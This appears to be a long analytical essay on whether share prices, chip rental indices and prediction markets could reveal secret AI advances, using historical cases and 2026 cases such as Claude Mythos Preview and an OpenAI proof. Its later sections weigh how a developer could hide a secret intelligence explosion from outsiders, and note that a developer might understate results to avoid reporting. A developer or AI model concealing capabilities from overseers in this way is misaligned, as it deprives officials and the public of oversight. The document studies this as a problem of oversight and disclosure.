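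| Country | Decisions | Estimated four-day return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo | 5 | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Guatemala | 4 | 16.5% | 5.3% |
| Iran | 3 | 7.4% | 1.8% |
| Chile | 4 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Cuba | 6 | −1.4% | 1.3% |

Congo contributes almost half of the average, and its estimate is the least precise. But the overall result holds up in several checks. Four-day returns were above their normal median after 18 of the 22 decisions, which would happen by chance about once in 300 tries. The effect vanished when Dube and colleagues shifted all the dates by up to 40 days in either direction. It remained when they dropped every day on which the *New York Times* mentioned the country and its leader, so public news is an unlikely explanation.

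Ten of the 22 decisions were in Chile and Cuba, where Dube and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices. In Cuba, this may be because newspapers had already reported so much about American plans to invade that formal approval wasn't news to investors, or because investors thought the invasion would fail.

No real company had an exposure of 100%. The average was 18%, so the average company's shares rose by only about 1.6%. United Fruit, which lost land in Guatemala, gained about 2.4% over four days. Its shares normally moved by about 1.2% a day, or 2.3% over four days if daily moves are independent, so this gain was ordinary. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that someone had just approved a coup should have raised that estimate to about 30% after seeing the gain. Dube and colleagues could find the pattern because they had the dates, from documents that had stayed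 secret for decades.

The researchers couldn't find out who was trading. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had once sat on United Fruit's board, and many early CIA officers came from Wall Street, so the secret had plenty of ways to reach investors. Staff at AI developers, chip companies and investment funds also know each other well. But the coup decisions were clearer signals, because everyone who heard about one could tell which way the shares should go. An employee who learns about a better AI model may not know whether it will raise or lower Nvidia's share price.

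### A fault that left no trace

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Four large companies had built or serviced its main parts. In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) followed the companies' shares minute by minute.

Investors began selling all four stocks once the news reached traders at 11:47. Sellers of Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, so outnumbered buyers that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it at 11:52. Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell fell by 5% to 9% but ended the day down 2% to 3%, while Morton Thiokol ended down 12%. Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues (1996), in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also found that investors had singled out Morton Thiokol within days.

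A presidential commission took until June to reach the same conclusion. It found that the booster's rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed in the cold. Morton Thiokol's market value fell by about $200 million on the day of the accident, close to Maloney and Mulherin's rough estimate of what the disaster eventually cost the company. Morton Thiokol depended more on NASA than the other three companies did, but that explains only part of its larger fall. NASA accounted for 18% of its sales and 9% to 12% of theirs, which would justify a fall of about 4.5% for Morton Thiokol.

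Before the Challenger accident, Morton Thiokol's shares showed no sign of the O-ring problem, although people at the company and NASA had known about it for at least a year. Three months before the launch, the company asked a meeting of engineers for help with the problem, and on the morning of the launch its engineers recommended a delay. Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual prices, trading volume or short sales (bets that a share will fall) around earlier launches. The shares were slightly up on the morning of the accident.

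It made sense for the engineers not to trade on what they knew. The fault would hurt the share price only if a seal failed badly, and most launches in cold weather might have gone well. Someone who sold before every launch would have lost money nearly every time. The same knowledge became valuable within minutes of the accident. For the same reason, prices might not reflect a secret weakness in an AI model, or an advance that its developer may never use.

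Maloney and Mulherin also couldn't identify who brought the knowledge to the market. Official records show no sales by Morton Thiokol's senior managers that day, but ordinary engineers didn't have to report their trades. Together, everyone who sold between the explosion and the trading halt avoided at most about $114,000 in losses. Trading singled out the company at fault even though the sellers gained so little, which makes it even harder to find the informed ones by looking for large profits.

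Nobody knows how many comparable secrets never affected a price, because researchers choose events that later became famous and governments haven't declassified every operation. Alchian's story has lasted partly because he was right. If another economist had used share prices to pick the wrong metal, nobody would have had a reason to suppress the memo or retell the story.

### Bets on AI releases

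An insider who knows about a new model can bet on it directly in a prediction market, without having to work out how it will affect Nvidia's shares.

Some bets placed before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 looked as though they came from people who knew its plans, but good timing alone doesn't prove that. Stronger evidence came in February 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. That finding came from the company rather than a court, and OpenAI didn't say which contracts were involved. Also in 2026, US authorities charged a Google employee over prediction-market bets.

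A winning bet is poor proof of inside knowledge. Suppose 1,000 new accounts make large bets on AI releases in a year. Ten belong to insiders, who always win, and the other 990 win 30% of the time. Only about 3% of the 307 winners are insiders, so an investigator who accused every winner would mostly accuse innocent people. She needs other evidence, such as a link between an account and an employee.

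Outsiders who want to learn from these bets have to recognise them before the release. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, a shared database that anyone can read, so an observer can see a new account make a large bet almost immediately. But in the example, only 1% of such accounts belong to insiders. The price may not help much either. If rumours often move a contract by 10 cents in a day, a 5-cent rise caused by an insider will go unnoticed. A larger bet would be easier to see, but few employees would risk a job worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to place one.

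Even a clear signal may come too late to be useful. The market on GPT-5's release date, for example, rose only four days before the release. That is enough time to make money from a contract, but very little for a government agency to repair its computer systems.

### What an AI contract measures

Most AI contracts are bets on when a company will release a model or which company will lead a ranking, not on how capable a secret model is.

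A contract might pay $1 if a developer releases its next model by 31 December. If it trades at 70 cents and a similar contract for 30 November trades at 30 cents, traders put the chance of a December release at about 40%, ignoring fees and compensation for risk. Someone who knew the launch schedule could make both prices very accurate without having used the model. Marketing staff and business partners often know the schedule, while a researcher who has seen impressive test results may not.

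Release dates are weak evidence of capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer has made a large advance, and that it has a 50% chance of releasing a model by the deadline if it has and a 45% chance if it hasn't. Someone who learns for certain that the release will happen in time should raise her estimate of a large advance only from 20% to about 22%. If the developer tends to hold back its strongest models for safety reasons, news of a release should lower her estimate.

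Contracts on the best model usually depend on a public leaderboard. One popular kind shows people two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which they prefer, then turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, the chance that people prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's lead in points. With a lead of 10 points, people prefer A's answer 51% of the time. With a lead of 100 points, they prefer it 64% of the time. A contract that asks only which company is first pays the same in both cases. It also can't detect progress that all the leading companies make together, since their order stays the same.

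These leaderboards can also reward a pleasant writing style, so a model that speeds up AI research may not rank first. Developers sometimes test unreleased models on the leaderboards under invented names, and traders who recognize one can predict the next leader from public evidence.

A contract on a difficult benchmark would come closer to measuring capability. If it paid out when a named developer passed a certain score by June, an employee who had seen that score in internal tests would have a reason to buy. But she would also have to believe that the developer would publish the result in time. The price is roughly

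chance of reaching the score × chance of publishing it in time if reached.

If a contract pays $1 only when a success is published, a price of 36 cents could mean a 90% chance of success and a 40% chance of publication, or the reverse. If the developer plans to keep the model internal, the chance of publication is close to zero, so the price is too.

### Which trades the law allows

The law affects how much of this knowledge reaches prices. US law on trading with secret knowledge is stricter for shares than for commodities.

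The modern rule on insider trading in shares grew out of a case in which staff at Texas Gulf Sulphur bought its shares after the company found valuable ore in Canada and before it told the public. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that insiders must either disclose important information or refrain from trading. Newhard points out that Castle Bravo came well before that case, so people who knew about the lithium faced less legal risk. Today an Anthropic engineer who bought Anthropic shares because of unpublished test results would probably break the law.

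An AI researcher might also break the law by buying shares in a company other than her employer. Courts can punish someone for misusing information that an employer gave her in confidence, whichever shares she buys. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, who worked for the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on a similar company, Incyte, whose shares rose when the news came out. A jury found him liable for insider trading in 2024, and he appealed. A researcher who buys Nvidia shares before her employer announces a breakthrough is in a similar position, though her liability depends largely on her employer's policies and on how clearly the secret affects Nvidia.

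Commodity markets work differently because many companies trade in them to hedge their own risks. A farmer who knows his harvest is poor may trade wheat futures without telling anyone. The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, kept that principle when it adopted Rule 180.1 in 2011. The rule bans fraud and manipulation, including trading on information obtained by deception or used in breach of a duty. It doesn't require traders to disclose what they know, and it generally lets a company trade on its own plans.

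A developer could therefore probably buy compute futures before placing a large secret order for chips. Suppose it plans to rent 50,000 H100s next June and expects its own order to push the rent from $2.80 to $3.20 an hour. The extra 40 cents would cost it $14.6 million over a 730-hour month. If it first bought futures on 50,000 GPUs at $2.80, they would earn the same amount. Its purchases would also push up the futures price, so outsiders would learn something before the order appeared in the rental market.

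The developer wouldn't be allowed to lie about its plans, or to rent chips mainly to raise the index and profit from its futures. It also couldn't use a cloud company's confidential information if it had promised not to. Its employees couldn't copy its trades in their own accounts. In 2015 the CFTC settled its first case of this kind under Rule 180.1, against a gasoline trader who had used his knowledge of his employer's orders to trade in personal accounts.

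Once compute futures begin trading, people could legally trade them using knowledge of a developer's private plans, and those trades could move a public price. Trading shares on such knowledge is mostly illegal.

US regulators treat contracts on exchanges such as Kalshi as derivatives, so Rule 180.1 also applies to them. An employee who bets on her employer's release date has probably misused confidential information. A developer that placed the same bet could manipulate the market by choosing the date to suit its bet, though it wouldn't be betraying its own confidence. Exchanges can also ban insiders through their own rules. A separate law forbids US government employees to trade on non-public information from their work, which would cover officials who test models before release.

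Strict enforcement protects other traders and helps developers keep secrets, but it also makes prices less informative. In the earlier model of many traders, halving the share of informed traders cuts the precision of the price to a quarter. An effective ban on insider betting would therefore remove much of what outsiders could learn from these markets.

### Why employees sell their shares

Employees of AI developers receive much of their pay in shares. If many of them suddenly wanted to sell, an outsider might suspect that they had seen disappointing results.

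Employees of a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer to sell their shares. In a tender offer, selected investors buy shares from staff at a fixed price. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. That was 64% of the $10.3 billion OpenAI had authorised. Selling less than the limit could reflect confidence in the company, but it could as easily reflect tax bills, the rules on who could take part, or the fact that many employees had already sold in earlier rounds.

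A simple formula from investment theory shows how little such sales reveal. The share of her wealth that a person should keep in one risky asset is roughly

expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance of the return),

where the extra return is the amount by which she expects the asset to beat a safe investment each year. Suppose an engineer has $4 million in her employer's shares and $200,000 in savings. She expects the shares to beat safe investments by 15% a year, their standard deviation is 60%, and her risk aversion is 3. She should keep

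0.15 / (3 × 0.36) = 14%

of her wealth in the shares, but she has 95% there. She should sell most of them even though she is optimistic.

If she sees excellent test results and doubles her expected extra return to 30%, the right share rises to 28%, so she should still sell most of what she has. To justify keeping all of it, she would have to expect an extra return of about 103% a year. An outsider who saw her sell would learn almost nothing about the tests.

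Outsiders also trade interests in private developers through brokers and investment vehicles. These trades produce prices more often than tender offers do, but developers restrict who may own or transfer their shares, and buyers can't always be sure what they are getting. The price may include high fees or reflect a shortage of shares for sale. Buyers also usually know less about the company than they would if it published regular accounts.

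### What a stock-market listing adds

Of the two best-known developers, Anthropic now discloses more to outsiders. It published its prospectus in November 2026 and has since sold shares to the public. OpenAI had still published no accounts of its own in early December, so its employees still depended on share sales that the company arranged.

When a company lists its shares, outsiders get audited accounts and a share price that changes throughout the day. Researchers can use the price for event studies, and they can check whether short selling or options trading increased before an announcement.

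US disclosure rules don't force a company to reveal a secret model. Between quarterly reports, a listed company has to announce certain events, such as a major acquisition, within four business days, and finishing a training run isn't one of them. The company mustn't mislead investors, but it can usually keep a technical advance secret until it has to correct or complete an earlier statement.

Senior managers, directors and very large shareholders have to report most of their trades within two business days. Engineers and researchers usually don't, although they may see a model's test results first. Maloney and Mulherin couldn't find out whether Morton Thiokol's engineers had sold shares because of the same gap in the records.

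The reports that do appear often reflect old information. Many executives sell through plans they set up in advance, which protect them against accusations of insider trading if they had no important secret information when they adopted the plan. Directors and senior officers must then wait at least 90 days before the first sale. If private models are two to three months ahead of public ones, anything they knew when they adopted the plan will often be public by the time they sell.

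Employees and early investors in newly listed companies face another delay. The banks that handle the listing usually forbid them to sell for up to six months afterward, though some sales are often allowed sooner. When the ban ends, thousands of employees can sell for the first time, and most have the same reason to do so as the engineer with 95% of her wealth in one company. Many would probably sell that day whether the company's next model was excellent or disappointing.

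## Private advances that became public later, and what markets had shown

Dube and colleagues could compare share prices with secret coup decisions because the US government later published the dates. A similar comparison is now possible for a few AI advances, because it is roughly known when the developer learned of them and when outsiders did. Three from 2026 have usable dates: Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the growing share of Anthropic's research that its Claude models lead, and a mathematical proof by an unreleased OpenAI model.

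### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, doesn't date those signs. It reports that the company responded by spending 24 hours checking the model for dangerous behaviour before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done this for any model. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

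Outsiders learned about the model by accident on 26 March. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One was a draft announcement that described the model as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity and expensive to run. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, and on 7 April it published the system card but gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software.

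The model was therefore in internal use for 30 days before the leak and 42 days before the announcement. Some customers already had early access when the leak happened, so their employees, like Anthropic's, could have traded on what they saw.

Chip rents rose in the same weeks. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's survey of one-year H100 contracts rose 13% between February and March, after a larger rise of 17% between January and February, when internal use had barely begun. SemiAnalysis also reports that these rents had passed $2 an hour by late January. Anthropic's staff may have had good evidence from training by then, so the early rise could still reflect private knowledge. But popular products and the memory shortage were already pushing rents up.

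Anthropic would also have struggled to rent many more chips in March. According to SemiAnalysis, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. A developer that suddenly needed chips for a new model would mostly have had to reassign chips it already had. Shares in neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius were near the bottom of their range for the previous 6 to 12 months, which makes it harder to attribute the higher chip rents to strong demand from developers alone.

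The timing fits B200 rents better. Ornn's index more than doubled between early March and late April, and a large model like Mythos Preview could benefit from the B200's extra memory. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to a competing index, reports that B200 rents rose only 24% in March. If Ornn's index also rose by 24% that month, most of its increase came in April, when the model was no longer secret.

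### What shares and bets did before and after the leak

Shares in cybersecurity companies fell quickly after the leak. By 15:15 GMT on 27 March, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler had each fallen 5.4% to 5.6% and Tenable 8.3%, according to ShareCompare (2026). ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* reports that the S&P 500 fell about 1% that day, so these shares fell roughly 4 to 7 percentage points more than the market.

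The fall suggests that earlier prices hadn't fully reflected what insiders knew, though investors may also have overreacted. Analysts at the bank Berenberg noted that Claude could already find weaknesses in software, so these functions weren't new in principle.

A public announcement caused cybersecurity stocks to fall when internal use began, though the fall could easily have been mistaken for insider selling. On 20 February Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for weaknesses, and the selling started within minutes. Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026) reports that by 24 February CrowdStrike had fallen nearly 17% in four days, and Zscaler 11%. CrowdStrike fell about three times as far after this product launch as it did on the morning after the leak.

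No prediction market contract measured Anthropic's private advance. On 9 February, traders on Polymarket gave a 56% chance that Anthropic would release "Claude 5" by 31 March, according to Mammoth Times (2026). That was two weeks before internal use of Mythos Preview began, and the traders were reacting partly to model names that had reportedly appeared in Google's cloud logs. An insider who thought Mythos Preview was the model they were waiting for would have known by March that Anthropic planned a cautious, limited release. She should therefore have bet against the contract, which would have lowered its price even though she knew of a large advance.

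The rules of Polymarket's contract on Mythos cite the leak, so the contract can't have existed in that form before 26 March. It paid out only if Anthropic released the model to the general public by 30 April. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, shows 900 traders and a volume of $285,000. Some of the last bets on a release sold for a tenth of a cent. That price was correct about the public release, but it didn't show that Anthropic's staff had been using the model for about two months.

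The same problem recurred in September, when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 for a small group of approved organisations. Hari (2026) explains in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* that a Kalshi market on the next Mythos-class model paid out because of a related model, Fable 5.1, while another on the public release of Mythos did not.

### Data that would separate the causes

To find out whether Mythos Preview affected chip rental prices, a researcher would need to know which companies rented chips, when, and for what purpose. She could then compare cloud companies that supply Anthropic with similar ones that don't.

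Suppose chip rents rose by 15% in a month at Anthropic's suppliers and by 11% elsewhere. The memory shortage should have affected both groups, so the remaining 4 percentage points might be due to Anthropic. If internal work used a quarter of the chip-hours that Anthropic added that month, about 1 point would be due to internal use, including Mythos Preview. This estimate could be too low, because customers who couldn't get chips from Anthropic's suppliers would have raised rents elsewhere.

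These numbers are invented, and the real ones are in private contracts and Anthropic's usage records. The share-price question is easier to study. A researcher could use daily prices, options trades and short sales between 24 February and 26 March to check whether anyone had bet heavily against cybersecurity companies before the leak, but would have to allow for the large public sell-off that began on 20 February.

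### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

On 17 September Anthropic disclosed that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages.

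This change has no single starting date. Anthropic may have calculated the February figure months later, though its researchers would have noticed that they were handing more of their work to Claude. Outsiders had some warning. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covered a disclosure in June. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered a risk report in August, in which Anthropic described its research as significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. By September, the main news was how quickly Claude's share had grown.

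Chip rents were higher in the summer than in the winter, but the indices show different paths in between. In late May, Silicon Data's H100 index stood at $2.64 after a steady rise, while Ornn's stood at $2.63 after jumping to about $3.20 and falling back. An observer looking for private progress would have seen a possible sign of it in Ornn's index and nothing unusual in Silicon Data's. For the B200, Digital Citizen gives a January rent of just under $5, about twice Ornn's figure for early March. Combining the two sources would therefore suggest that rents fell by about half, which probably didn't happen.

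Even a perfect index might have missed this advance. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each needed the equivalent of one H100 at $2.64 an hour, they would cost

30,000 × $2.64 × 8,760 hours ≈ $694 million a year.

That is about 4% of Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026. The real number of chips per agent could be several times higher or lower. But on this estimate, AI could take over much of a developer's research without much effect on the rental market.

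### A proof from an unreleased model

OpenAI's advance was private for a much shorter time. N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* reports that OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and that by 1 September staff had seen its performance improve greatly. They gave it famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and by 5 September it had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the result on 8 September.

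NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes the 166-page manuscript as very hard to follow, but mathematicians interviewed by NPR thought the proof was technically correct. Outsiders could therefore check the result without access to the model.

The work took a lot of computing power for a mathematics problem but very little for OpenAI. By the final stage, about 10,000 agents were working at once, and OpenAI's chief research officer said the cost was "emphatically in the millions of dollars", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*. If it was $5 million and an H100 rents for $2.70 an hour, that would pay for about 21,000 H100s for the 88 hours the agents took. That is about 1.2% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

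Rumours of related work had already spread. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, made a breakthrough on 15 August with the help of AI models from both companies. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI heard by 1 September that somebody had solved two of the famous problems. OpenAI started its own effort partly in response.

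The rumour was wrong. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* explains that the pair had proved a related result about fluids without friction. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars partly because of an exaggerated story about a competitor's employee. If it had needed to rent chips for the work, an observer who saw the order might have concluded that OpenAI had already made an advance, even though the order came before the proof.

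### The cases compared

"Not examined" in the table means that nobody has checked prices for this comparison. Prices may exist, and they may have changed.

| | Mythos Preview | Claude's share of research | OpenAI's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knew | By 24 February; earlier signs undated | Gradually, February to August | Model's improvement by 1 September; proof on 5 September |
| Outsiders learned | Leak on 26 March; announcement on 7 April | Partial disclosures in June and August; figures on 17 September | Announcement on 8 September |
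| Chip rents in between | One-year H100 contracts +13% from February to March; B200 up, by different amounts in different indices | Higher by late May; H100 indices disagree on the path | Not examined |
| Shares in between | Cybersecurity shares already falling over a public product; prices from 25 February to 26 March not examined | Not examined | OpenAI unlisted; other companies not examined |
| Prediction markets in between | No known contract on Mythos; "Claude 5" at 56% on 9 February, later prices not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

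An observer could not have learned of any of these advances from anything in the table before the developer disclosed them or they leaked. But three cases are too few to judge how well market signals work. Even if a signal had appeared in all three, its true rate could be as low as 37%, because a signal with that rate would appear in all three about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). By the same reasoning, if it had appeared in none, its true rate could be as high as 63%.

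The comparison also leaves out periods without private advances, so it can't show how often rents jump during them. Nobody can reliably list those periods, because outsiders don't know when developers had no private advances.

All three cases are known because a company chose to disclose them or lost control of its files. Advances that stayed secret could have affected markets differently, especially if they needed more compute. Most of the early dates come from the companies themselves, though Buckmaster gives some independent support for OpenAI's timeline. He says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompts only a few days before they spoke, after word of his work had reached the company.

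### Keeping a much larger advance secret

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. Some people worry that a developer could go through one in secret. Two common replies are that the developer would need to raise enormous sums and that its data centres would be impossible to hide.

A six-month intelligence explosion would probably run in data centres that already existed. If a developer buys its capacity a year or more ahead, as Anthropic does, chips ordered at the start would arrive after the explosion was over. A building full of chips looks the same whether they serve customers or run internal research agents. Someone might calculate that a company had far more chips than its customers needed, but the errors in compute accounting can easily hide a large project.

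Much of the money for an intelligence explosion might be available too. Nobody knows what one would cost, but rough guesses range from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion near the middle. Investors have privately financed other projects of that size, including the Gorgon gas project in Australia, which cost about $54 billion. Anthropic's compute commitments for the year to September 2027 are also that large, so it could start an intelligence explosion without telling investors about a new project. A developer could also raise money by continuing to sell its older models, or by offering a better one to a few customers who would pay a great deal for it, such as trading firms.

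But developers still have to pay for their commitments, which gives them strong reasons to sell good models. In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on compute for its customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. Moving half of that compute to secret research would have freed $1.19 billion of compute but reduced revenue by about $8.1 billion, assuming that revenue fell in proportion. A listed company would have to show a revenue loss that large in its quarterly accounts.

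Taking the chips from ordinary research would avoid that loss, but the developer's older models would still have to compete with rivals' new releases. A developer therefore loses least from secrecy when it has a long lead, though the loss grows as competitors catch up. Stix and colleagues nevertheless expect that developers may only ever use some of their most advanced systems internally.

Employees could also make the advance public. Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September, and Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure added to public anxiety about AI. A general warning like this needn't reveal how capable a particular model is. The rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge was much more specific and reached a competitor within 17 days, but its main claim was wrong.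 An intelligence explosion that lasted several months would give staff more time to leak and outsiders more chances to check what they heard.

### What disclosure would have shown

Stix and colleagues recommend that developers write a system card before deploying a powerful model internally, and share the card with selected staff and government agencies. If Anthropic had done this for Mythos Preview, officials could have had a description of its abilities by 24 February, 30 days before the leak. They would have learned that the model was especially good at finding flaws in software, which they could not have learned from changes in rents or share prices.

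Developers can reveal gradual changes by publishing figures regularly. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to keep publishing its automation measure to narrow the gap between what AI companies and the public know. Monthly figures from February onwards would have shown the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work led by Claude growing by an average of about 4 percentage points a month. But Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that companies have no standard way to measure this share, and that an AI system rating AI-generated work may be a poor judge.

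Anthropic could also publish figures that outsiders currently have to guess, such as the share of its inference that goes to internal models. This would make compute accounting more accurate. Anthropic can already sort some of its computing by purpose, since it calculated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July.

Monthly reports would have been too slow to warn officials of OpenAI's proof, which became public 11 days after training began. A rule requiring a report within a few days of a large jump in performance might have given them about a week's notice. Such a rule would need to define "large", and a developer might understate its results to avoid reporting.

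A made-up example shows how much officials could learn from disclosure. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a developer has made a large advance. If it has, there is a 90% chance that it will report the advance. If it hasn't, there is a 2% chance that it will mistakenly report one. After a report, officials should raise their estimate to 92%, compared with 26% after the jump in chip rents in the earlier example. Without a report, they should lower it to about 2.5%.

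That last figure depends on developers reporting their advances honestly. If they hid half of the advances they would otherwise have reported, the chance would still be about 12% after a month without a report. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', which would make hiding an advance harder. Chip rents don't depend on anyone's honesty in the same way, but in these cases they contained too little information to replace a report.
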